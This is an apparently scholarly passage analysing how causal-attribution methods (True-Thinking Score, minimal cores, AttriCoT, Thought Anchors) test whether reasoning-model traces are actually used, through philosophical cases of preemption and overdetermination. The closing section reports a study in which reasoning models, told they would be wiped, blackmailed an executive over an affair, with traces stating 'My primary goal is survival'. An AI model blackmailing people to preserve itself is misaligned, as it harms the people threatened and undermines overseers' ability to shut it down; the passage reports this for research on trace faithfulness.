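They also show how to average the score when the structure is uncertain. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the language model used both steps or that it used step A and kept step B as a backup. If holding UB at 0 is allowed, the expected score is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4 for step A and ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = 1/4 for step B. These numbers partly reflect the researcher's uncertainty, so they would change with better evidence about the same run.

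### Idle checks and half doses

Critics have found cases in which the definitions seem to give too many causes or too few. In one, known as bogus prevention, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Under the original and updated definitions, the antidote is a cause of his survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Halpern points out that under the modified definition the antidote is not a cause by itself, though it is still part of one, together with the absence of poison.

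Checks in a reasoning trace can work like the antidote. Suppose step A is correct and the language model then writes a check that would have caught any error. Let N be 1 if step A has no error, and K be 1 if the check is present. Then Y = N ∨ K, which is the parallel equation with different letters. A check that found nothing therefore has the same equation as a second derivation of 102.

Halpern replies by ranking situations by how normal they are and ignoring contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened, or not comparable with it. A cup that contains poison and no antidote is arguably such a contingency, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. For a language model that seldom makes mistakes, the same rule might exclude an uncorrected error in step A.

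Normality is harder to apply when the candidate cause affects the frozen variable. In another version of the story, the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If the poisoning is frozen and the antidote removed, the victim dies, so all three definitions count the antidote as a cause of his survival. Halpern rejects this result because the assassin would not have poisoned the cup if the antidote had not been in it. But the test of step A also freezes a variable at a value it would not have kept. Anyone who uses normality to rule out the antidote as a cause must explain why the same reasoning does not rule out the setting that shows step A to be a cause.

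Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, makes the opposite complaint that the modified definition misses some contributors. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. Jane's half dose is neither a cause nor part of one, because removing Julie's dose is enough to save Bob. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, both women would have to act differently for Bob to live, and Jane's half dose becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on what Julie could have done instead.

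The same could happen if a language model drew on weak support for 102 in step A and strong support in step B. Step A would not count if the researcher deleted step B, but it might count if the researcher replaced step B with a vaguer version. The model used step A in both cases, so the modified definition can miss a step that the model used.

Halpern discusses a similar case, in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Halpern is unsure what the right answer is and suggests giving the smaller polluter some degree of blame based on uncertainty about the amounts. That approach may suit a court, but whether a language model used a step does not depend on anyone's uncertainty.

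Dyrkolbotn proposes that a possible cause should count as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. Applied to traces, this would reverse the usual burden of proof, since a relevant step would count as used until someone showed that another route had produced the answer instead. This presumption is reasonable for poison that Bob is known to have swallowed, but less so for a sentence in a trace, because a language model can write a sentence that has no effect on its answer.

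### Finding the right variables

The definitions give clear results for the 17 × 6 trace because the example came with its equations. In a real run, the text does not show the value of UB. Editing the text cannot hold UB at 0 either, because the method requires step B to stay intact. Finding UB's value and holding it fixed both require access to the network's internal activity.

The choice of variables can also determine the result, as Halpern shows with a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. His argument applies to the parallel version. If the causal model contains only A, B and Y, the modified definition identifies the pair of steps as the cause. The researcher could add a variable R for "102 came from step B alone", with R = B ∧ ¬A and Y = A ∨ R. Holding R at its actual value of 0 makes the answer depend on step A, so A is a cause by itself and B is not part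 of any cause. If the researcher instead adds separate variables for "from A alone", "from B alone" and "from both", each step is a cause by itself.

Halpern considers this a strength, because the variables show which details of the process matter to the person asking. But when the question is whether the model used a step, the extra variables need to correspond to something in the network. A researcher who adds R without evidence that the language model gives step A priority has assumed the conclusion.

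Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, calls the choice of an appropriate causal model "more a matter of art than science", but he gives some rules. One is that different values of a single variable should exclude each other logically, not just causally. Replacing UA and UB with one variable for "which step the model drew on", with values A and B, would therefore be a mistake. That variable would hide the fact that using step A keeps the language model from using step B, and it would have no value for a run that used both.

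### The cost of the search

Even with complete equations, someone must find a suitable set of variables to freeze. If a trace has 20 steps, each with one variable for whether the language model used it, then testing one step leaves 19 variables that could each be frozen or left free, which gives 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so computer scientists generally expect it to need exponential time in the worst case. The problem is even harder under the original and updated definitions.

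*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every cause of an outcome under the modified definition. It starts from the outcome that did not happen, here an answer other than 102, and works backwards through the equations to find every combination of values that would have produced it. It then builds a map of the sets of earlier variables worth testing. For each set, it tries every way of dividing the variables into those that change and those that stay frozen, and checks whether the result is among the combinations it found. Finally, it discards any cause that contains a smaller cause.

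Woydt and colleagues prove that, given correct equations, this procedure misses no causes and reports no false ones. They work through examples with the same structure as both versions of the 17 × 6 trace. For the parallel structure, the algorithm returns only the pair. For preemption, it returns Suzy's throw and her hit, which correspond to A = 1 and UA = 1. For each cause, it identifies Billy's miss as the fact to hold fixed, without being given it in advance.

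The number of checks can reach 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables that feed into the outcome, because each can be changed, frozen or left alone. With 14 such variables, that is about 4.8 million checks. Shortcuts removed over 97% of the sets on average in randomly generated causal models with at least ten variables and moderate to dense connections.

Memory is the tighter limit. All 390 test cases with up to 15 variables ran on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, but attempts with 16 variables ran out. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations to store. If every step needs one variable for whether it is intact and another for whether the language model used it, 15 variables cover a seven-step trace and its answer. That would have been enough for most of the traces in the 2023 experiments, but not for the long traces of reasoning models. The algorithm also can't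 derive the equations that describe the network, so they must all be supplied in advance.

### When the answer is partly a matter of chance

The definitions so far assume that the context determines everything that happens, so they don't directly apply to a language model that chooses its words partly at random. Hitchcock restricts both of his papers to deterministic cases, and remarks in the later one that probabilities help with some problems but create others. Woydt and colleagues leave probabilistic causation for future work.

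One solution is to treat the random draws as exogenous variables, so the run is deterministic once they are fixed. A researcher can then damage a step and reuse the same draws. But the damage changes the probabilities of later words, so the same random number may select a different word. Which word it selects depends on how the software turns random numbers into words. Two programs with identical probabilities could therefore produce different counterfactual outputs for the same run.

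The alternative is to ask how the damage affects the probability of the answer, as Lewis does in his chancy version of dependence. Preemption can make this comparison misleading. Suppose the model uses step A whenever that step is intact, and answers 102 in 90% of those runs. When step A is damaged, the model uses step B, which is clearer, and answers 102 in 99% of runs. Damaging step A raises the probability of 102 by nine percentage points, so the step looks like a hindrance even on a run in which the model copied 102 from it.

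Holding UB at 0 corrects the error. If the language model answers 102 in 5% of runs when it uses neither step, damaging step A while UB stays at 0 lowers the probability of that answer from 90% to 5%.

This correction requires the value that UB had on the run in question, which repeated sampling does not provide. The language model in the earlier example copies its result from step A in 95% of runs and from step B in the rest. A thousand new runs would reveal these percentages, but not which step the model used on the run under investigation. An investigator with the network's weights can feed the saved text back through it and recompute its internal activity at each word. Without the weights, the investigator can conclude only that there is about a 95% probability that the model used step A.

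## Testing a step with the other steps intact and then damaged

A researcher who cannot look inside the network can still disable a backup step by damaging it. If step A of the 17 × 6 trace contains a wrong total, the model can no longer copy 102 from it, so any support that step B gives to 102 should become detectable. Several recent methods take this approach, testing a step or a set of steps under more than one condition. They detect used steps that a necessity test misses, but they can also count a step as used when the model did not use it.

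### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways a step can contribute to an answer. A conjunctive step works only together with the steps before it, so damaging it changes the answer. A disjunctive step, such as a check or a second derivation, provides another way to reach an answer that the earlier steps already support, so damaging it may not change the answer. Their True-Thinking Score combines a necessity test, which detects conjunctive steps, with a sufficiency test, which detects disjunctive ones.

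To score a step s, the method treats the steps before it as its context, C. It creates a damaged step, s′, and a damaged context, C′, by raising or lowering numbers by 1, 2 or 3. In step A, for example, 42 might become 44. These changes hardly affect the length or wording. If the tested step contains no numbers, the method deletes the step, but in the context it changes only numbers.

The step and the context can each be intact or damaged, which gives four texts. After each one, the researchers stop the model, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of y*, the answer it gives after the complete trace. This early exit keeps the model from writing anything new. The score is built from two differences:

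necessity effect = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)

sufficiency effect = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|).

The vertical bars remove minus signs, so a step that makes the answer less likely also counts as influential.

For step B of the 17 × 6 trace, the context is step A. Suppose the model gives 102 these probabilities:

| | B intact | B damaged | Difference |
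|---|---|---|---|
| A intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| A damaged | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Step B's score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.75) = 0.38. It would have scored 0.01 on a necessity test alone, and a researcher would probably have called it unused.

The sufficiency effect of step B depends on both the 0.80 and the 0.05. If the model had also given 102 a probability of 0.80 with both steps damaged, it would have been getting the answer from somewhere other than those steps, and the effect would have been zero.

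### Credit for an idle step

A score of 0.38 does not show that the model used step B. Damage affects the parallel and preemption versions of the trace in the same way, so all four probabilities, and therefore the score, can be the same whether the model used both steps or used only step A, with step B as a backup.

Combining the four numbers differently would not help, because only the 0.98 comes from the original text, and either version could produce it. The other three measure what the model does after a researcher changes something. In the story of the two assassins, an investigator could stop the first from taking aim and watch the second kill the dictator. That would prove the second was ready to shoot, but not that he fired when no one intervened.

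Steps that state the answer are especially likely to receive this false credit. Suppose a trace ends with "So 17 × 6 = 102", but the model has already reached 102 and doesn't use the sentence. If a researcher damages every earlier step, the sentence may be the only place where 102 still appears, and the model may copy the answer from there.

The latest version of Zhao and colleagues' paper, from May 2026, has a similar example outside mathematics. One question asks where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works, and the original reasoning includes the step that bookstores are designed to sell both books and periodicals. The step has no numbers to change, so another language model, GPT-5, rewrites it to make the same claim about train stations, which are also among the options. A model that picks whichever option the step names will show a large effect, whether or not the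 original step was necessary for its answer.

A large effect in the sufficiency test shows that the model can use the step, but not whether it did so when the other steps were intact. To treat the step as used, a researcher needs further reason to think that the model was not relying on the earlier steps alone.

### What early exit leaves out

If the researcher stops the model right after the tested step, no later step can serve as a backup by repeating the result. However, the score then describes an interim answer. When the researcher tests step A, the model has to answer before it has seen step B.

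Suppose that, at this point, the model gives 102 a probability of 0.97 if step A is intact and 0.05 if it is damaged. Step A has no earlier steps to damage, so both effects are 0.92, and so is the score. But the model might take its final answer from step B and use step A only when nothing later is available. Step A would then score 0.92 even though the model did not use it on the full run. Step B would have received the high score if it had come first, so two derivations that do the same job can score very differently because of their order.

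Early steps in a long problem can have the reverse difficulty. After a sentence such as "Let x be the number of red marbles", a model may still be far from the answer. The probability of y* is then close to zero whether or not the sentence is intact, even if the whole later derivation depends on it. In the May 2026 version, Zhao and colleagues classify some low-scoring steps as "setup", meaning that they introduce notation or variables, and suggest that the model may not rely on them to compute its answer. But early exit would often give these steps low scores even if the model did rely on them.

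The score also tries only two contexts, one with every earlier step intact and one with damage throughout. A step with ten predecessors has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible contexts if each predecessor can be intact or damaged. Sometimes the informative one lies in between. Suppose step B consists of two sentences, B₁ with the products 120 and 18 and B₂ with the subtraction, and the model needs both of them to get 102 by this method:

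Y = A ∨ (B₁ ∧ B₂).

B₂ cannot produce 102 when the researcher tests it in a damaged context, because B₁ is damaged too. When B₁ is tested, the subtraction has not appeared yet. Neither sentence makes a difference with step A intact, so both score zero even if the model used them together with step A. Damaging step A while keeping B₁ would show what B₂ contributes. Treating the whole alternative derivation as one step would also work, but someone has to recognise it as a unit.

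### Published scores

The October 2025 version tested three reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, an American invitational competition, the average score was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that few steps strongly affect the answer, and call steps with little or no effect "decorative".

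The 0.7 cutoff is a poor way to count used steps. A perfectly conjunctive step has a necessity effect of 1 and a sufficiency effect of 0, because it cannot work once its context is damaged. A perfectly disjunctive step has a necessity effect of 0 and a sufficiency effect of 1, so both kinds score 0.5. To pass 0.7, a step needs both effects above 0.4, which means the model has to follow it whether the earlier steps are intact or damaged. A sentence that just states the result could do this, which may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average in the October version. The 2.3% therefore leaves out clear examples of both kinds of step that the score was designed to find.

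Very low scores are harder to explain by duplication between steps. The May 2026 version covers models of up to about a trillion parameters and counts the steps that score 0.005 or less on MATH, another set of competition problems. These made up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. They had almost no effect whether the other steps were intact or damaged. If the numerical damage disabled a single earlier step that duplicated one of them, that duplicate would not account for the low score.

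That condition does not always hold. In one example from the May version, damaging a verification step by Nemotron3-Nano changed the probability of its answer by about 6 × 10⁻¹² with the context intact and 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ with the context damaged. The answer was cot x, the cotangent of x, which contains no number. If an earlier step had already arrived at cot x, changing the numbers around it would not have removed that result, so the damaged context could still have contained a backup.

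In a numerical example from the October version, a model works out the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.142 inches, and rounds it to 4.14. It then writes "Wait", calculates √2 to more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. Zhao and colleagues also report that damaging the steps before such low-scoring checks could turn a right answer into a wrong one, even though the checks might still contain enough to correct it. This is good evidence that the model did not rely on its check to catch errors. It is weaker evidence about the undamaged run, where the check and the first calculation agreed, because the model may follow the first calculation only when the two conflict.

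Nobody can directly observe whether the model uses a step, so they look for support in the network's internal activity. They subtract the average activity at low-scoring steps from the average at high-scoring steps. They then add or subtract this difference at other steps and check whether the model starts or stops following those steps. In two such tests on MATH, differences based on the full score changed the model's predictions in 38.0% and 62.5% of cases, compared with 10.0% and 41.6% for differences based on the necessity effect alone.

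The improvement suggests that the sufficiency effect adds information. But the paper's usual cutoff for a high-scoring step is 0.9, which requires both effects to be at least 0.8, so no purely disjunctive step can qualify. The gain may come from the low-scoring group, where the sufficiency effect removes redundant steps that a necessity test would have grouped with the inert ones.

### The same results, read as decoration

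Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, also combine tests of necessity and sufficiency, but they interpret the results in nearly the opposite way. They remove each step in turn, show the model each step alone, and run three trials with the steps shuffled, so a six-step trace needs 15 queries. The test costs one or two dollars per model and task, and it works on commercial models that return only text.

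Alongside necessity, they report sufficiency, the share of steps that recover the original answer when shown alone. Basu and Chakraborty count necessity as high above 30% and sufficiency as high above 50%. They call reasoning decorative when necessity is low and sufficiency is high. Some of the results from their ten-model version are:

| Model and task | Necessity (%) | Sufficiency (%) | Their reading |
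|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, sentiment of reviews | 0.1 | 98.2 | Decorative |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R, medical questions | 1.7 | 88.9 | Decorative |
| Kimi-K2.5, grade-school mathematics | 1.4 | 90.9 | Decorative |
| MiniMax-M2.5, sentiment of reviews | 37.1 | 60.7 | Truly faithful |
| Small models (average), grade-school mathematics | 55 | 14 | Context dependent |

One review reads, in full, "very, very slow". In its reasoning steps, GPT-5.4 writes, among other things, that the phrase emphasises a flaw, that the tone is critical, and that extreme slowness usually means a bad experience. It calls the review negative whichever step is removed, and also when given any single step alone. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that every step is redundant and that the model's answer was already fixed.

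Zhao and colleagues classify a step with low necessity and high sufficiency as disjunctive, and count it as true thinking. Basu and Chakraborty intend their sufficiency test to prevent redundant reasoning from being mistaken for decoration. They argue that if each step alone recovers the answer, the model is not combining information across steps. That is correct, but a model can use two steps without needing to combine them. In the parallel version, the 17 × 6 trace has a necessity of 0% and a sufficiency of 100%, so a model that used both steps would be classed as decorative.

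In a two-step trace, the sufficiency test adds little to the necessity test. Removing step A leaves the same text as showing step B alone, apart from the wording of the request, so if A has low necessity, B almost certainly has high sufficiency. Claude Opus averaged 2.8 steps on grade-school mathematics, and the study excluded traces with fewer than two steps, so many of Opus's traces on those problems must have had only two.

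The more important difference is that Zhao and colleagues' sufficiency test subtracts the probability of the answer when the tested step is damaged as well, while Basu and Chakraborty's does not. Basu and Chakraborty's prompt for a single step also still includes the review, so GPT-5.4 receives the words "very, very slow" whichever step it is given. Its 98.2% may therefore largely measure how well it classifies reviews without using the step.

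A separate experiment in the later, 16-model version of the paper provides a rough baseline by asking for answers without written reasoning. On sentiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about one percentage point more accurate without a trace than with one. Its sufficiency on that task was 96.7%, but the steps account for little of that, since the model could classify the reviews equally well from their text.

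By contrast, Kimi-K2.5 solved only 2% of the mathematics problems without a trace, but a single step recovered its original answer 90.9% of the time. Subtracting the 2% gives a sufficiency effect of roughly 0.89, and averaging that with a necessity of 0.014 gives about 0.45. This is close to the 0.5 that a perfectly disjunctive step receives on the True-Thinking Score. Basu and Chakraborty called these steps decorative based on their numbers, but with a baseline the same numbers look more like overdetermination or preemption.

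The estimate is crude because the baseline measures correct answers, while the sufficiency score measures agreement with an earlier answer. Kimi may also have written new reasoning when given a single step, in which case less of the score is due to the step. A cleaner test would use the same prompt with an irrelevant sentence in place of the step.

The table below compares the two methods on the 17 × 6 trace, assuming that a model able to multiply internally does so reliably and that damaged steps do not mislead it.

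| What the model did on the original run | Can it multiply without a written step? | True-Thinking Score of B | Step-level reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used A and B | No | 0.38 | Decorative |
| Used A, with B in reserve | No | 0.38 | Decorative |
| Used A and B | Yes | About 0 | Decorative |
| Used neither | Yes | About 0 | Decorative |

The subtraction separates models that need at least one written step from those that do not, but neither method separates models that used step B from those that did not use it.

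A high necessity score in the step-level test is also hard to interpret. Given the same slow review with only the step saying that its tone conveyed frustration, MiniMax called the review positive. This looks more like an unstable answer than careful use of reasoning. Similarly, Nemotron-Ultra had a necessity of 73% on medical questions but answered only 26% of them correctly. If almost any change to the prompt alters a model's answer, every step will appear necessary. Giving the model the complete trace again and counting how often its answer still changes would provide a baseline for necessity too.

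### The smallest set of steps that keeps the answer

Testing steps one at a time, or against one damaged context, reveals little about larger groups of steps. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) instead look for a minimal core, the smallest subset of steps that preserves the model's answer. A stricter version must also keep the probabilities of the possible answers close to their original values.

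Checking every subset of a trace with T steps would take 2ᵀ trials. Chowdhury and Manocha instead use a greedy method that needs at most about T² trials. It starts with the full trace and deletes one step at a time. Each time, it finds the steps it can delete without changing the answer and deletes the one whose loss does least harm. It stops when deleting any remaining step would change the answer. The final set can be larger than necessary, because reaching the smallest set sometimes requires a different combination of deletions.

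They applied it to four models on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. On average, 46% of the steps were removable, which cut traces from 9.9 steps to 5.3. The share of removable steps was 61% for GPT-5 on grade-school mathematics and 34% for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. Under the stricter requirement, the overall average fell to 39% or 34%, depending on how closely the probabilities had to match.

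The shortened traces led to the original answer 86% of the time. This is lower than expected, since the method is supposed to delete a step only if the answer stays the same. Random variation between trials might explain the gap.

A model may have used a step even if that step is removable. Suppose a trace contains two copies of each of five results that the model needs. Any set with one copy of each result is a minimal core, so there are 2⁵, or 32, cores, and half of the steps are removable even though the model may have read all ten. In the 17 × 6 trace, step A is one minimal core and step B is another. Chowdhury and Manocha note that a core need not be unique, and their method breaks ties by the order of the steps, so position may determine which of two equivalent steps it keeps.

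The greedy method can even return a core containing only idle steps. In the preemption version, if the method deletes step A first, the model uses step B instead and still answers 102. The method then keeps step B, because deleting it too would leave no written support for the answer. The resulting core omits step A, which actually produced the answer. A researcher who wants to know which steps could have supported an answer should therefore look for all the minimal cores, and report a single core only as one sufficient set of steps.

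A minimal core is a smallest set of steps whose survival keeps the answer. Conversely, when the intact steps are the only variables, a cause under Halpern's modified definition is a smallest set whose damage changes the answer. The parallel trace has two cores of one step each and one cause made up of both steps. Finding either kind of set shows that A and B are interchangeable, which no score for a single step can show.

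Chowdhury and Manocha compared the greedy method with a quicker one that measures the harm of removing each step only once, at the start, and then deletes steps in order, beginning with those whose removal did the least harm. When each method had to remove half of the steps, the greedy method kept the answer 79% of the time, the quicker method 70%, and random deletion 47%. Duplicate steps would produce this kind of gap between the first two methods. If steps A and B are duplicates, each may seem harmless to remove, so the quicker method may delete both. The greedy method measures again after deleting one, and by then removing the other does harm. Other interactions between steps could also contribute to the gap.

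The same issue affects Chowdhury and Manocha's finding that support is concentrated in a few steps. They measure how much the model's loss rises when each step is removed, and find that the top three steps account for 65% of the total rise. But a duplicated step adds almost nothing to that total, however much the model used it. They therefore describe the measure as unique marginal support rather than a step's total causal contribution.

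When given the cores, models that had not written the traces reached the original answer 85% of the time, compared with 88% for full traces and 64% for random selections of the same length as the cores. The cores therefore contain information that supports the answer, but other models' success with them does not show that the model that wrote the trace used that information.

### How a linear model shares the credit

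*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the structural equations from experiments on the trace. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the question and the model's output into units, usually sentences. It removes one unit at a time, keeps the remaining text fixed, and measures how the removal changes the log-probability of every later unit. It can therefore show which steps support an intermediate result and which support the final answer.

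For each unit of output, AttriCoT fits an equation of the form

log-probability = γ + β₁I₁ + β₂I₂ + … ,

where Iⱼ is 1 if earlier unit j is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient βⱼ is the credit that unit j receives. The equation is linear, so it assumes that each unit contributes the same amount whatever else is present. A backup breaks this assumption, because it matters more when the other step is gone.

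The probabilities from the 17 × 6 example show how much difference this makes. Suppose that removing a step has the same effect as damaging it did. The logarithm of the probability of 102 is then −0.02 with both steps, −0.03 without B, −0.22 without A and −3.00 without either. By default, AttriCoT uses only the full trace and the traces with one unit missing. Without any further adjustment, the fit simply reproduces the individual falls:

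| Runs used in the fit | Credit to A | Credit to B | Predicted fall if both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace, A removed, B removed | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| The same runs, plus both removed | 1.58 | 1.39 | 2.98 |

The actual fall when both steps are removed is 2.98, so the default fit misses about 93% of it. Adding the run without either step to the fit corrects the total and splits the credit almost equally. Each step now receives the average of its effects with the other step present and absent, as in the True-Thinking Score, except that the scale here is logarithmic. However, the fit now predicts a fall of 1.58 when only A is removed, while the actual fall is 0.20.

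Wei and colleagues have a variant that includes such runs. It doubles the number of trials by also removing randomly chosen pairs of units. A text with 50 units has 1,225 pairs, and the variant tests 50 of them, so a particular redundant pair has about a 4% chance of being tested. A researcher who suspects that two steps duplicate each other would do better to remove that pair deliberately.

AttriCoT was tested with four reasoning models and five sets of questions. For each unit of output, the test removed up to a fifth of the earlier units, choosing the highest-ranked, and measured how far the output unit's log-probability fell. Removing the units AttriCoT ranked highest nearly always caused a larger fall than removing those ranked highest by Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks one sentence at a time. The variant with pairs improved the result on grade-school mathematics by less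 than 1%.

That small improvement does not show that redundancy is rare. Few of the random pairs would have been duplicates, and the evaluation removes only the top-ranked units. If the default method gives two redundant steps almost no credit, both rank near the bottom, and the evaluation may never remove them together.

Wei and colleagues list using a linear equation and removing units one at a time among their method's limitations, and mention that functions with "and" and "or" could replace the sum. An "or" term would fit the 17 × 6 trace much better. But it would fit the parallel and preemption versions equally well, so step B would still get credit on runs in which the model answered from step A alone.

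## Removing a step whose content comes back later

When a researcher removes a step and lets the model continue writing, the model may restate the same idea a few sentences later and reach the same answer. The unchanged answer makes the idea look unimportant, although the model may have relied on it in both runs. This may happen in some of the runs that Jia and Mu call silent bypass.

The later text often already contains the removed step's idea, so keeping that text fixed doesn't solve the problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) edited single steps in four ways, including deletion and filler, and left the rest of the trace intact. The outcomes of the four edits were highly correlated, which the paper attributes to models recovering the answer from the other steps.

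### How a sentence forestalls its own replacement

Suppose that a model's trace for 17 × 6 includes the idea of splitting 17 into 10 and 7. Let S be 1 if that sentence is in place, R be 1 if the model states the idea later, and Y be 1 if it answers 102:

R = ¬S

Y = S ∨ R.

This is early preemption, as with the two assassins, because the model does not write the idea later if it has already written it. Removing the sentence changes R from 0 to 1, so the answer stays at 102.

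Hitchcock's solution is to remove the sentence while holding R, which records whether the idea returns later, at its actual value of 0. R is easier to hold fixed than whether the model used a step, because a researcher can read R from the text. The researcher can discard the continuations in which the idea returns, or cut them off at the point where it does.

### Three measures of a sentence's importance

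In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of measuring how much a sentence matters. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten competition mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

Forced-answer importance is a version of the early answering test. The researchers stop the model just before and just after a sentence and make it answer at once, 100 times at each point. They then compare the two distributions of answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

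D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers x. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical, and it is large if P often gives answers that are rare under Q.

Forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning can miss the importance of a sentence that starts a useful line of work. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading zero does not count. In sentence 13, the model suggests converting the number to decimal first, which eventually leads it to 19. An answer forced at that point does not show the sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

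Resampling importance lets the model finish. For sentence Sᵢ, the researchers keep the text before it and generate 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 without it. If A is the answer with the sentence and A′ the answer without it, then

resampling importance = D(p(A′) ‖ p(A)).

When a sentence is removed, the model may replace it with one that means the same. Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for sentence 13, two of which led to the right answer. One of those two was another suggestion to convert the number to decimal first.

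Counterfactual importance therefore counts only the continuations whose first new sentence, Tᵢ, differs in meaning from the original:

counterfactual importance = D(p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)).

To compare meanings, a separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below 0.8, which was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

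Calculations had the most forced-answer importance, but plans and expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", had more counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. The counterfactual pattern also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Bogdan and colleagues infer that high-level sentences steer a reasoning trace and that earlier text often determines its calculations in advance.

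This does not show that the model used its calculations less. Once the model has planned to convert 66666 to decimal, it has few alternatives to working out 6 × 65,536, so it will probably write that product again if a researcher removes it. Replacements for calculations indeed differed in meaning from the original less often than replacements for plans did. Bogdan and colleagues call this "overdetermination", meaning that the context strongly constrains what the model can write next. In philosophical terms, it is closer to preemption, because the replacement was not part of the original run.

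They also measured how much one sentence changes the probability of another. In a problem about the page numbers of a book, the model writes a sentence adding up how many times the digit 4 appears. Including that sentence made the model 22 percentage points less likely to recheck the 4s in the hundreds place later. Rechecking a step is different from restating it, but the result shows that written text can make later text less likely, as assumed in the equations.

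### Removing the idea each time it returns

Counterfactual importance checks only the first new sentence, so the removed idea can still return in a later one. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a measure called resilience, the number of interventions needed before a sentence's content stays absent.

To measure it, they remove the sentence, let the model continue, and find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, they cut the text at that sentence and let the model continue from there. They repeat this until no close match appears or they reach a maximum number of rounds. Their pseudocode counts how many times the content returned, so a sentence whose content never returns scores 0, even though removing it took one intervention.

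A high score shows that the model tends to come back to an idea, but it might do the same with a stock phrase that has no effect on its answer. Macar and colleagues therefore also measure what happens when the content is gone, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

counterfactual++ importance = D(p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)).

The condition now covers every sentence from the point of removal onward.

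### One hundred continuations

Suppose the model answers 102 in 95 of 100 runs when the sentence about splitting 17 is in place. A researcher removes it and generates 100 continuations:

| What happens to the idea | Continuations | Answer 102 |
|---|---|---|
| The model restates it at once | 20 | 19 |
| The model starts differently but restates it later | 70 | 65 |
| The model never states it | 10 | 3 |

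The three resampling measures use different parts of these results. The divergences below are calculated with natural logarithms, and all answers other than 102 count as a single outcome.

| Measure | Continuations counted | Answer 102 | Fall from 95% | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling importance | All 100 | 87% | 8 points | 0.05 |
| Counterfactual importance | The 80 that start differently | 85% | 10 points | 0.07 |
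| Counterfactual++ importance | The 10 without the idea | 30% | 65 points | 1.50 |

The idea hardly matters by the first two measures, but the third shows that the model seldom reaches 102 without it. This effect is hard to see in the first two measures because most continuations restate the idea and get the answer right, and they far outnumber the few that don't restate it.

In this example, resampling importance underestimates a sentence that the model tends to restate, although Bogdan and colleagues suggest it may overestimate such sentences. The 20 continuations that restate the idea at once are right 95% of the time, just as often as the original runs, so including them makes the two distributions more alike. When the restating runs match the originals like this, resampling importance is at most the counterfactual importance multiplied by the share of runs that start differently, here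 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.056.

The 65-point fall measures the effect of removing the idea from the text entirely, so it cannot show which sentence the model used. If the original trace had stated the idea twice, testing the first statement would remove both. The first would then receive a high score even if the model had taken its answer only from the second.

### Blackmail, hints and job applications

Macar and colleagues applied their measures to a scenario in which a model acts as an AI assistant at a fictional company. Emails reveal that an executive will wipe the assistant at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

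Under ordinary counterfactual importance, all types of sentence looked about equally important. Under counterfactual++ importance, plans such as threatening to expose the affair scored higher than other types. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience, returning about one to four times after removal. Their divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, a change in probability from 50% to 47% gives a divergence of roughly 0.002.

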